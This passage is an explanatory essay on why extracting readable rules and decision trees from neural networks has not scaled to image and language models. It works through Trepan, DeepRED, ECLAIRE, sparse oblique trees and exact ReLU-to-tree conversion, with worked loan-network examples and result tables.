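# Why rule and tree extraction has not scaled to language and high-dimensional models

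## Rules, trees and the networks they are meant to explain

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can read. A network learns by adjusting thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nothing in those weights explains a decision in words. Researchers began to extract rules from networks in the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 methods for feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. Most were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Nobody has yet produced a readable set of rules for an entire image or language model.

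### A small tree and its rules

Suppose a bank has trained a network to approve or refuse loans from three facts about each applicant: annual income, existing debt and years in the current job. A decision tree for the same task begins at a single node, the root, which tests one of these quantities. The result sends the applicant down a branch, either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a decision. In this tree the root tests income, the next node tests debt, and the last one tests years in the job. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule:

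- If income is below $40,000, refuse.
- If income is at least $40,000 and debt is below $10,000, approve.
- If income is at least $40,000, debt is at least $10,000 and the applicant has spent five years or more in the job, approve.
- If income is at least $40,000, debt is at least $10,000 and the applicant has spent less than five years in the job, refuse.

A rule is thus a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) defines these conditions formally. The root has the condition "true". If a node with condition C tests T, one child has the condition "C and T" and the other has "C and not T". Every applicant therefore satisfies exactly one of the four rules.

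A node's split variable is the quantity it tests. All the splits above are axis-aligned, meaning each compares one variable with a threshold. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold, for example "income minus twice the debt is at least $20,000". Oblique splits can make a tree much smaller, but a sum of fifty weighted terms is hardly easier to read than a unit of the network.

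Learning algorithms usually grow a tree from the top, choosing at each node the test that best separates the answers. A common measure is information gain, the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the answer. If 8 of 16 applicants were approved and 8 refused, the uncertainty is 1 bit by the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. If the income test puts 6 applicants on one side, all refused, and 10 on the other, 8 of them approved, the small group has no uncertainty left and the large one has 0.72 bits. The average over all 16 applicants is 0.45 bits, so the test gains 0.55 bits. The algorithm picks the available test with the largest gain, then repeats the procedure in each group. The method works well when single variables are informative on their own.

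If the answers come from the network rather than from the bank's records, the tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model built to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. If the tree and network agree on 92 of 100 new applicants, fidelity is 92%. Fidelity should be compared with a baseline, because if the network approves 95% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf marked "approve" has a fidelity of 95%.

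### Querying the network or taking it apart

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) introduced the taxonomy the field still uses in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists the taxonomy's five criteria: the language of the rules, how much of the network's interior a method uses, the quality of the rules, how much computation the method needs, and whether it carries over to other kinds of network. Later surveys have mostly sorted methods by how they use the interior.

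Pedagogical extraction ignores the network's internal structure. It feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and learns rules from the pairs. Early versions searched through candidate rules and checked each one against the network, which soon requires too much computation. With n yes/no inputs there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, because a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion. Trepan, a tree-growing algorithm from 1995, avoids that search by treating extraction as an ordinary learning problem with an unlimited supply of labelled examples. Because the network returns an output for any input, Trepan can generate new inputs for the lower nodes of a tree, where few real examples remain. Pedagogical methods also work on any model that returns outputs, even if its weights are secret.

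Decompositional extraction derives rules for individual units and combines them. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the example of a unit with five yes/no inputs, weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, which switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Inputs one and two together contribute 10, so a valid rule is that the unit is on whenever those two are on and input five is off, whatever the values of the other two. Once every unit has its rules, substitution eliminates the hidden units. If the output is on whenever hidden unit A is on, and A is on whenever inputs one and two are on, then inputs one and two suffice for the output. DeepRED applies this idea to networks with several hidden layers by fitting decision trees to their units. The approach relies on treating each unit as either on or off, and the combined rules are readable only if the units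 stand for something a person would recognise. Andrews and his co-authors also included an eclectic category, for methods that use knowledge of the network's interior to help a learner that still relates inputs directly to outputs.

These methods all had much the same goal. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs in the same way as the network. Craven's thesis adds that a method should scale to networks with many inputs and units, and should not require a special architecture or special training. The description was normally meant to be global, covering the network's behaviour on every input; 78 of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues found are global. A local explanation, which covers only one decision or its neighbourhood, is easier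 to get right, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that local rules tend to be more faithful than global ones.

A doctor who relies on a diagnostic network wants a global account of how it reaches its decisions, and a scientist may hope that such an account will reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Training a tree directly on the data would have been simpler, but networks predicted better on some problems, and researchers hoped extraction would keep that advantage in readable form. Craven and Shavlik (1999), who had built some of the extraction methods, wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had not had the impact it should have.

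### Predicting, reproducing and explaining

This work is hard to judge partly because "explaining the network" can mean several things. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that researchers were asking for rules that were both accurate and faithful, although the two aims conflict wherever the network is wrong. Accuracy is how often the rules match the true answer, and fidelity is how often they match the network's answer. Suppose the bank's network judges 85 of 100 borrowers correctly. A tree that copies it everywhere has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 85%. A tree that corrects five of the fifteen mistakes and copies the rest has a fidelity of 95% and an accuracy of 90%. The second tree is better for a bank that only wants good lending decisions, but an auditor who wants to know whom the network will refuse needs the first.

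Zhou proposed dropping fidelity as a criterion when the goal is a good readable classifier, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. That clears up the confusion between predicting a label and reproducing the network's output. But Zhou also treated faithful reproduction as the way to learn a network's "working mechanism". This doesn't seem to follow, because networks can compute identical outputs in different ways.

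Two loan networks can make the same decision on every applicant who passes the income test but compute it differently. The first has one hidden unit, which switches on when debt is high and time in the job is short, and the network refuses the loan if that unit is on. The second has one unit for low debt and another for a long time in the job, and the network approves the loan if either is on. The tree above has perfect fidelity to both networks on these applicants, but ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network's activity to see what changes in its output, distinguishes them. Removing the first network's hidden unit makes it approve everybody, while removing the second's low-debt unit makes it refuse people with little debt who have just changed jobs.

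*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, requires a mechanistic explanation to name internal variables, derive predictions from them, and test those predictions by intervening on the model. High fidelity on ordinary inputs does not meet that standard, but a tree can still be useful if the goal is only to know what the network will do.

### Inside a modern network

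Some changes in networks since the 1990s directly affect extraction. A unit still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result to produce its activation. In older networks that function was usually S-shaped and levelled off at two extremes, so treating the unit as a switch was a tolerable approximation. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU has a clear "off" state but no single "on" state, since its activation can be any positive number.

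A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, a typical layer combines attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with a small feedforward network, which processes each position separately.

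Attention lets a model use information from the text so far. At each position, the model scores that position and every earlier one, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) gives the usual formula, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The model then mixes information from those positions in proportion to their weights. In "river bank", a large weight on "river" can move the vector at "bank" towards the meaning of a shore. A layer contains several such mechanisms side by side, called attention heads, each with its own scores.

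These vectors represent properties of the text, such as that it is in French or that a quotation is still open. Interpretability researchers call a property that a network represents internally a feature, and they often find it as a direction in the activations, which is a particular pattern across many units. Features are hard to identify from single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that superposition can only be useful if each feature is rarely active, since otherwise the features interfere with one another.

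Two units can store three features with little error if the features are rarely active together. The two units span a plane, and each feature is assigned a direction in that plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU cuts to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two features are active at once, the readings along their directions are only 0.5.

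Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this packing. Each is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the common version, the total activity of the latents. Researchers label a latent, for example as "legal language", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A transcoder also uses a few active latents, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Researchers use latents as the parts of circuits, which are graphs of how internal components influence one another to produce a behaviour.

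Many papers call latents features, but the latents a tool finds may differ from the features the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) assessed fifty open questions about superposition and reported negative findings on six. These concern the dictionaries, including whether their directions match the model's own features or mixtures of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, adds that many features are probably spread across several layers, and that a dictionary for one layer cannot properly capture such features.

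### Three proposed reasons for the failure

There are three common hypotheses about why rule and tree extraction could describe a loan network but has not scaled to language models, and they make different predictions.

Rule and tree extraction may have failed to scale because the variables it splits on have no meaning. Income is a sensible thing to test, unlike the brightness of one pixel or the identity of the seventeenth token in a text. Craven quotes Michalski's 1983 requirement that the parts of a learned description be "comprehensible as single 'chunks' of information". A pixel test fails this requirement however short the tree is, and it usually gains little information as well. Testing hidden units instead need not help, because individual units typically do not stand for clear logical entities, as Thrun observed in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed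 Representations*. If meaningless variables are the main obstacle, trees over meaningful ones, perhaps latents, should be both readable and faithful.

Another possible explanation is that the trees grow too large. A tree that computes whether an odd number of n switches are on must test every switch on every path, so it needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 8 for three switches and about a billion for thirty. Other functions need far fewer, and a network with a million inputs could in principle have a tiny tree. But Thrun's experiment with a robot arm shows that the problem can arise even with a small network. Thrun trained a network with five hidden units to model the arm's movement, and extracted rules for which joint angles were safe and which would drive the arm into its table. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the possible configurations, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%.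 The joint angles were meaningful variables, but the boundary between safe and unsafe was curved, and rules made of intervals could only approximate it with ever smaller boxes. If this hypothesis is right, a tree of readable size should lose fidelity as the task gets more complex, even with good split variables.

The last possible explanation is that an input's meaning depends on its context. More debt counts against every applicant in much the same way, but "good" means something different after "not" than after "very", and a pixel that belongs to an ear in one photograph belongs to the sky in the next. Craven had already noted that the effect of one input in a network may depend on the values of others. A tree can express such dependence by testing for "not" first and treating "good" differently on each branch, but it then has to repeat much the same subtree under many different contexts,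 so context can itself make the tree grow. Experiments can still distinguish the effect of context from that of growth. If context is the obstacle, small rules should work within a narrow setting and fail when the surrounding text changes, and extraction should do best on tasks where an input means the same thing wherever it appears.

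## Small tables and handwritten digits: Trepan and DeepRED

Researchers tried the first extraction methods on tables with named columns, so meaningless variables were hardly a problem. Trepan still deserves a close look because Craven and Shavlik wrote that it "scales well to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces".

### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan is a pedagogical method, meaning that it treats the network as an oracle and learns from its outputs. It grows a tree much like C4.5, a tree-learning program widely used in the 1990s, but with some important changes.

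One change is that Trepan adds artificial inputs at the lower nodes. If the table has 300 loan applicants, a node four tests down might receive only 12 of them, too few to choose a fifth test with confidence. Trepan therefore generates more applicants who satisfy every condition on the path to that node. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial combined, to choose each split.

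To generate an applicant, Trepan draws each variable separately, from the frequencies in the training data or, for a continuous quantity, from a smooth curve fitted to them. It can therefore produce a combination of income and debt that no real person has. The version in Craven's thesis re-estimates these distributions lower in the tree, which captures some but not all of the dependencies between variables. On a task of diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when Trepan used no artificial inputs, and Craven thought the likely cause was that those inputs ignored dependencies. The problem is presumably much worse for images. Drawing every pixel independently produces speckle, and a network's output on speckle is a poor guide to its output on a handwritten 7.

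Trepan also uses m-of-n tests, which an input passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold. For the loan network, one such test might be "at least two of: income of $40,000 or more, debt below $10,000, five years or more in the job". A tree that tests one variable at a time needs five nodes for this. The saving grows quickly, since "at least five of these ten" replaces 252 separate conjunctions, although the reader still has to keep ten conditions in mind. To build a test, Trepan starts with the best single condition and keeps adding others, either raising m or leaving it unchanged, as long as the test separates the classes better.

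Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. Trepan instead expands whichever node offers the largest possible gain in fidelity, which it scores as

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity covers those inputs alone. A node that 40% of applicants reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first. A node becomes a leaf once Trepan is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same output from the network. Growth also stops when the tree hits a size limit that the user sets, which was 15 internal nodes in the published experiments. Because of the best-first order, the user gets a reasonably good tree wherever the limit falls.

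### Four tables with at most 64 inputs

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (a type of DNA sequence), recognising protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. Each network had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units.

| Task | Inputs | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes in Trepan's tree |
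|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four tasks, the tree Trepan extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the data, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The m-of-n tests can't fully explain this advantage, because a learner that used the same kind of test on the original data also did worse than Trepan on every task. Trepan's trees were also small. For protein coding, its tree had 10 internal nodes containing 36 conditions in total, while C4.5's had 155 internal nodes.

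The claim about scaling had much less evidence. The largest of these tables has 64 columns, while the smallest standard image task, handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. In his thesis, which covers more tasks, Craven acknowledges that his experiments do not measure scalability directly. He offers indirect evidence, such as a successful extraction from groups of 20 networks with more than 10,000 weights and biases in total, but those networks had only 23 input variables.

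The thesis also shows mathematically that the time needed to expand one node is at most proportional to m²n³v², where m here is the number of examples, n the number of inputs and v the largest number of values that a categorical input can take. This bound is polynomial, so Trepan avoids the combinatorial explosion that made earlier searches through candidate rules impractical. Still, going from 64 inputs to 784 raises the bound about 1,800-fold, although the time grows only in proportion to n if Trepan doesn't use m-of-n tests. More importantly, the analysis treats the size of the tree as a constant that the user chooses, so it does not show how faithful a tree of that size will be.

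Craven's results suggest that the main difficulty was the number of inputs the network relied on. Letting the tree grow larger raised its fidelity for heart disease, but hardly at all for promoters. Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 inputs. A tree that tests a few conditions at a time needs many nodes to reproduce a decision that depends slightly on each of many inputs. An image classifier is likely to be an extreme case.

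### DeepRED and the cost of substitution

Trepan does not use the network's internals. Zilke tried to use them in a master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, after finding no extraction algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on a network with several hidden layers. Zilke's algorithm, DeepRED, extends an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer.

DeepRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every unit. It then uses C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer. Suppose one rule from that tree is "refuse if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 5 is at most 0.3". DeepRED treats each condition, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", as a yes/no label for the training examples and grows another tree to predict that label from the previous layer. It repeats this for every condition in every tree until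 it reaches the inputs, leaving out units that appear in no tree.

The result is a stack of small rule sets, each describing one layer in terms of the layer below. To get rules about the inputs, DeepRED has to merge them by substitution, which multiplies the number of rules. Suppose an output rule has three conditions, and each condition holds under any of four rules about the layer below. Choosing one of the four for each condition gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combined rules. If each of the lower rules has two conditions, every combined rule has six. Substituting once more, again with four rules per condition, turns each of the 64 rules into 4⁶ = 4,096, for a total of 262,144 rules from one output rule.

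Many of the combinations contradict themselves or contain redundant conditions, and DeepRED deletes these as it goes. This often reduces the number of rules, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the number of layers. Errors can also build up, because each tree only approximates the conditions it replaces.

Zilke tested DeepRED on five small networks, varying the settings of C4.5, the share of the training data it received, and the amount of pruning, which removes inputs that barely affect the network's accuracy. Each run could use up to 10,000 MB of memory and run for up to 24 hours.

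| Network | Inputs | Hidden units by layer | Runs | Completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data I | 5 | 10, 5 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial data II | 5 | 10, 5 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letters | 16 | 40, 30 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10, 5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| XOR | 8 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

About 46% of the runs failed, and every out-of-memory failure happened during merging. The network for the first artificial task had only five inputs and 15 hidden units, yet two-thirds of its runs ran out of memory, so substitution can evidently exhaust memory even without high-dimensional inputs.

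The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Zilke reduced the task to telling zeros from all other digits, which the network did with 98.8% accuracy. Only four DeepRED runs finished, all with pruning. In another run, without pruning and with a tenth of the training data, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, but the computer couldn't finish measuring their fidelity within the 24-hour limit.

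The successful runs produced either very simple or very large rule sets. One produced a single rule that tested one pixel and had 87% fidelity. Another reached 94%, but its rules contained 120,426 conditions in total. C4.5 described the network better without using its internals. Trained only on the network's outputs, it reached about the same 94% with eight conditions, and 96% with 271.

DeepRED did far better on XOR. The task is to decide whether an odd number of eight switches are on. Training a network to do this is hard, so Zilke built one by hand. Small groups of units compare the switches two at a time, and later layers compare the results. C4.5 learned nothing from the network's outputs, because no single switch is informative. DeepRED was given 150 of the 256 possible inputs and extracted rules that matched the network on all 106 test inputs. This worked because a tree for one comparison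 only needs examples of the four combinations of two switches, regardless of how the other six are set.

This is evidence that a network's internal structure can help extraction. But the units in the hand-built network have clear logical roles, which trained units usually lack, and using the internal structure doesn't make the final rules easier to read. The 128 rules, with eight conditions each, amount to a list of every input with an odd number of switches on. "Compare the switches in pairs, then compare the results" would be a much better explanation. DeepRED's intermediate trees contain that explanation, but substitution removes it. Zilke considered keeping the intermediate structure visible in the final rules, but left that for future work.

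### Removing the exponential step

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this multiplication with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's output directly from that layer's units. It then treats each rule's whole condition, say "unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 5 is at most 0.3", as one yes/no label, and learns rules that predict this label from the inputs. In the earlier example, DeepRED replaced three conditions separately and had to combine the answers in 64 ways. ECLAIRE replaces all three at once, so if four rules are enough to predict when they hold together, it adds only four. It then pools the rules from all layers and predicts by vote.

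When ECLAIRE uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, to learn its trees, its running time is at most proportional to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of examples and m is the maximum number of units in a layer. The table below compares ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that also uses C5.0. The last column shows C5.0 trained on the network's outputs, without access to its internals. Each cell gives the average number of rules, the running time and the fidelity.

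| Task | Inputs | DeepRED with C5.0 | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs, plus eight irrelevant ones | 10 | 9,150; 391 s; 88.1% | 87; 4 s; 91.4% | 1; 0.2 s; 53% |
| Breast cancer subtype | 1,000 | 4,141; 329 s; 92.3% | 48; 61 s; 94.7% | 22; 21 s; 93.0% |
| Gamma-ray detection | 10 | 5,143; 708 s; 81.0% | 396; 58 s; 87.4% | 58; 3 s; 85.4% |
| Neutrino detection | 50 | 263; 3,983 s; 86.4% | 1,485; 2,931 s; 94.6% | 151; 87 s; 94.1% |
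| Letters | 16 | 16,203; 2,849 s; 4.1% | 1,219; 473 s; 55.7% | 468; 5 s; 60.3% |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, and its results vary less. DeepRED averaged 9,150 rules on XOR with a standard deviation of about 16,000, because small changes in the intermediate trees multiply. DeepRED's rule set on neutrinos is smaller only because it was heavily pruned. Without such heavy pruning, most runs exceeded the six-hour limit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report each method with the settings that did best on the test data, so all the figures are probably somewhat too favourable.

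ECLAIRE compares less favorably with plain C5.0. Outside the XOR task, which suits methods that use the network's interior, it gains between half a point and two points of fidelity on the two-class tasks in the table, but produces two to ten times as many rules. On letters, with 26 classes, it does worse than the plain tree. Switching to another tree learner, CART, raised both to about 85%, with 3,706 rules for ECLAIRE and 1,094 for the plain tree, too many in either case for anyone to read. ECLAIRE made extraction feasible for deeper networks, but its rule sets still get longer as the task gets harder.

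The breast cancer result shows that a large number of inputs is not enough to prevent rule extraction. The network had 1,000 inputs, more than an MNIST image has pixels, and 48 rules averaging fewer than three conditions reproduced 94.7% of its outputs. Always naming the more common subtype would be right for 76% of patients, so the rules capture a good deal beyond that baseline. Each input was a measurement of gene activity, and a given measurement means much the same thing in every patient.

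### Pixels as split variables

Pixels are different. Suppose a tree for MNIST contains the rule "if pixel 412 is above 0.3, the digit is not a zero", with brightness running from 0 to 1. Counting along the rows from the top left, pixel 412 is the twentieth in the fifteenth row, about halfway down and right of centre. The rule could be highly faithful, meaning that the network classifies nearly every test image with ink there as a digit other than zero.

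A reader learns very little from a test of whether pixel 412 has ink. The ink might belong to the stem of a 4, the crossing of an 8 or the right-hand side of a narrow zero. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the choice of 412 over 411 may be due to chance in the sample. If the whole image shifts three pixels to the left, the digit is the same and the network may well give the same answer, but the stroke that was on pixel 412 is now on pixel 409, so the tree needs another branch with much the same tests at different positions. Rules over pixels work as well as they do on MNIST largely because the digits are centred and of similar size.

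This also helps to explain DeepRED's one-pixel rule with 87% fidelity. The pixel was probably near the middle of the image, which is blank inside a zero and inked in many other digits. If so, the rule is a reasonable summary of how zeros differ from other digits in this collection. We can't tell from the fidelity score whether the network detects a hole, a closed curve or something else. Rules like this mostly won't work for photographs, because an object can appear anywhere in them and at any size.

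### Sparse oblique trees over a network's own features

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, argue that the early successes were misleading. They write that the problems and networks of the 1990s were very small, and that a tree trained directly on the data was nearly as accurate as the network, so it was no surprise that a small tree could imitate the network.

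The Trepan results only partly support this. C4.5 was within four points of the network on voting and protein coding. On heart disease it was 13.5 points behind, yet Trepan still extracted a tree with 94.1% fidelity. Craven had picked tasks on which networks did better than trees. The point about size is harder to dispute. Learners such as C4.5 and CART test one variable at a time, and Hada and colleagues say that such trees can imitate a network accurately only on small, low-dimensional problems.

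Their alternative changes the tests and the variables. The tests are sparse oblique splits, which use a weighted sum of the variables with most weights set to zero. Oblique splits suit networks better than single-variable splits because a network's units also compute weighted sums. Zilke gives the example of checking whether one number is at least as large as another. One unit with weights 1 and −1 does this exactly, while C4.5 may need a separate split for every training example in the worst case.

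Hada and colleagues split an image classifier in two. They keep the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, unchanged, and use a tree to replace only the later layers, which turn features into a class. The tree's variables are the activations of a layer inside the network. Craven had similarly suggested in 1996 that the model under study might supply higher-level features for Trepan.

To train the tree they use an algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization, which starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, then improves it to reduce

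classification loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights).

It adjusts one node at a time, holding the others fixed. For each training image that reaches the node, it checks whether the left or right subtree would classify the image better, then fits a weighted sum to send each image to the better subtree. Each leaf predicts the most common class among the images that reach it. Over repeated passes, the penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and nodes whose weights are all zero drop out of the tree. A larger λ gives a simpler and usually less accurate tree.

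They tried this on VGG16, a standard image network, using colour photographs from 16 classes, such as lions, school buses and coral reefs. They chose a layer with 8,192 units.

| Classifier | Variables used | Nodes, including leaves | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 itself | 8,192 | – | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 1,366 | 39 | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 408 | 31 | 9.56% |
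| CART tree on the same features | 619 | 1,381 | 21.2% |

A tree with 39 nodes thus comes within about a percentage point of the network. On all ten MNIST digits, a 27-node tree over the features of a small network called LeNet5 had a test error of 1.67%, against 0.61% for the network. An oblique tree trained directly on the pixels had 75 nodes and an error of 5.69%. The same kind of tree is therefore smaller and more accurate when it splits on learned features, as one would expect if splitting on pixels is a large part of the problem.

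But better variables are not sufficient if the tree can only test them one at a time. CART had the same learned features and produced a far larger and much less accurate tree. Hada and colleagues also used a rotation to mix the 8,192 features, which preserves all the information but spreads it across different combinations of units. After the rotation, the error of a sparse tree rose to 11.3%. The network's individual units, or at least small groups of them, evidently carry information about particular classes.

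In the 31-node tree, classes with similar surroundings tend to share a branch. Planes are grouped with school buses and sports cars, and ships with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. This grouping suggests that the network relies on backgrounds such as roads and sea, and might misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

Hada and colleagues also went beyond measuring fidelity and intervened on the network. To steer every image towards "Siberian husky", for example, they followed the tree's path to that leaf, switched off the units whose weights could divert an image from the path, and slightly raised the activations of those that favoured it. With these changes, the original network, run without the tree, gave the chosen class for nearly every image. This worked for all 16 classes, and only around 200 of the 8,192 units were critical to the change. The result is good evidence that the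 tree found units that influence the network's decisions. It doesn't show that the network performs the tree's tests, because strongly favouring one class's units could have this effect whatever the order of the computation.

The tree is also less readable than its size suggests. The 31-node version has 15 internal nodes and uses 408 features, so each internal node sums at least 27 weighted activations on average. In the more accurate tree, the average is at least 72. None of these units has a label saying what it represents, and the tree leaves out the layers that compute them from pixels, where most of the recognition happens. Hada and colleagues describe finding out what such features represent as an open research problem.

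## The exact decision tree of a network, and how fast it grows

Trepan, DeepRED and ECLAIRE only approximate a network, but *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn any network of ReLU units into a decision tree that gives the same output on every input. Each node tests whether a unit is on, and each leaf holds a linear function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) gives a formal proof. The remaining difficulties are the tree's size and what its nodes test.

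### Converting a three-unit network by hand

Once we know which ReLU units are on, the rest of the calculation is weighted sums of weighted sums, which collapse into a single weighted sum of the inputs.

Suppose a small loan network takes an applicant's income x and debt y, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It has units A and B in its first hidden layer and unit C in its second:

- A = ReLU(x − y − 2)
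- B = ReLU(y − 1)
- C = ReLU(A − B − 1)

The network's score is C − B, and it approves the loan if the score is positive.

The root of the tree tests whether A is on, that is, whether income minus debt exceeds $20,000. The next level tests whether B is on, that is, whether debt exceeds $10,000. The test for C depends on the branch. If A is on and B is off, C's sum is x − y − 3, so the tree tests whether income minus debt exceeds $30,000. If both are on, C's sum is (x − y − 2) − (y − 1) − 1 = x − 2y − 2, so the tree tests whether income minus twice the debt exceeds $20,000. If A is off, C's sum is at most −1, so C is off and the tree doesn't test it.

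| A | B | C | Score at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 |
| off | on | off | 1 − y |
| on | off | off | 0 |
| on | off | on | x − y − 3 |
| on | on | off | 1 − y |
| on | on | on | x − 3y − 1 |

Three units have eight on/off patterns, but two of those patterns are impossible, so the tree has six leaves. An applicant with $80,000 in income and $20,000 in debt reaches the last leaf and scores 8 − 6 − 1 = 1. The network gives the same answer, since A is 4, B is 1, C is 2, and 2 − 1 = 1. To give a decision instead of a score, the tree must also test whether x − 3y exceeds 1 at the last leaf. The other leaves don't need a test because the score at each one is zero or has a fixed sign.

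The same procedure works for a network of any depth. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the tables of weights between layers, the output is

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x,

where x now stands for all the inputs, with an extra input fixed at 1 to carry the constants. D₁ and D₂ are tables with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The tests for the second layer come from the rows of W₂D₁W₁. They change with D₁, which is why C has a different test on each branch. Aytekin extends the construction to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position.

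The network stores C's weights once, while the tree needs a new test for C on every branch where C's state is not yet determined. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. They used this result to train trees. Because oblique trees are hard to train directly, they trained a network whose on/off patterns define such a tree and then converted it.

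### Exact but unreadable

With a single input, the exact tree can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, and removing contradictory and redundant tests left five. Each leaf covers an interval on which the network's output is a straight line. The breakpoints are at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network evidently did not learn the curve's symmetry. For all x above 1 it computes 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 32 at x = 10 instead of 100.

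This works because, with one input, every test reduces to comparing that input with a threshold. With more inputs, each test is on a weighted sum, which in a fully connected network generally includes all of them. The root of the exact tree for a handwritten-digit network would test whether a weighted sum of 784 pixels is positive, and the nodes below it would apply the same kind of test with other weights. A convolutional network is slightly better because each of its early tests covers only a small patch of the image, but it needs a separate test for every patch.

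Villani and McBurney write that computing such a tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour" of the network, which seems too strong. The tree does separate the network's behaviour into cases, and its nodes correspond to real units, which is not guaranteed for a surrogate learned from outputs. But it contains the same weights as the network, multiplied together and copied many times, and a weighted sum of 784 pixels is no easier to understand in the tree than in the network's first layer.

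In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) accept that their exact trees are "possibly too complex to understand". They use the linear functions at the leaves to calculate how much each input contributed to an output, which gives a ranking of inputs rather than a set of rules.

### Counting the leaves

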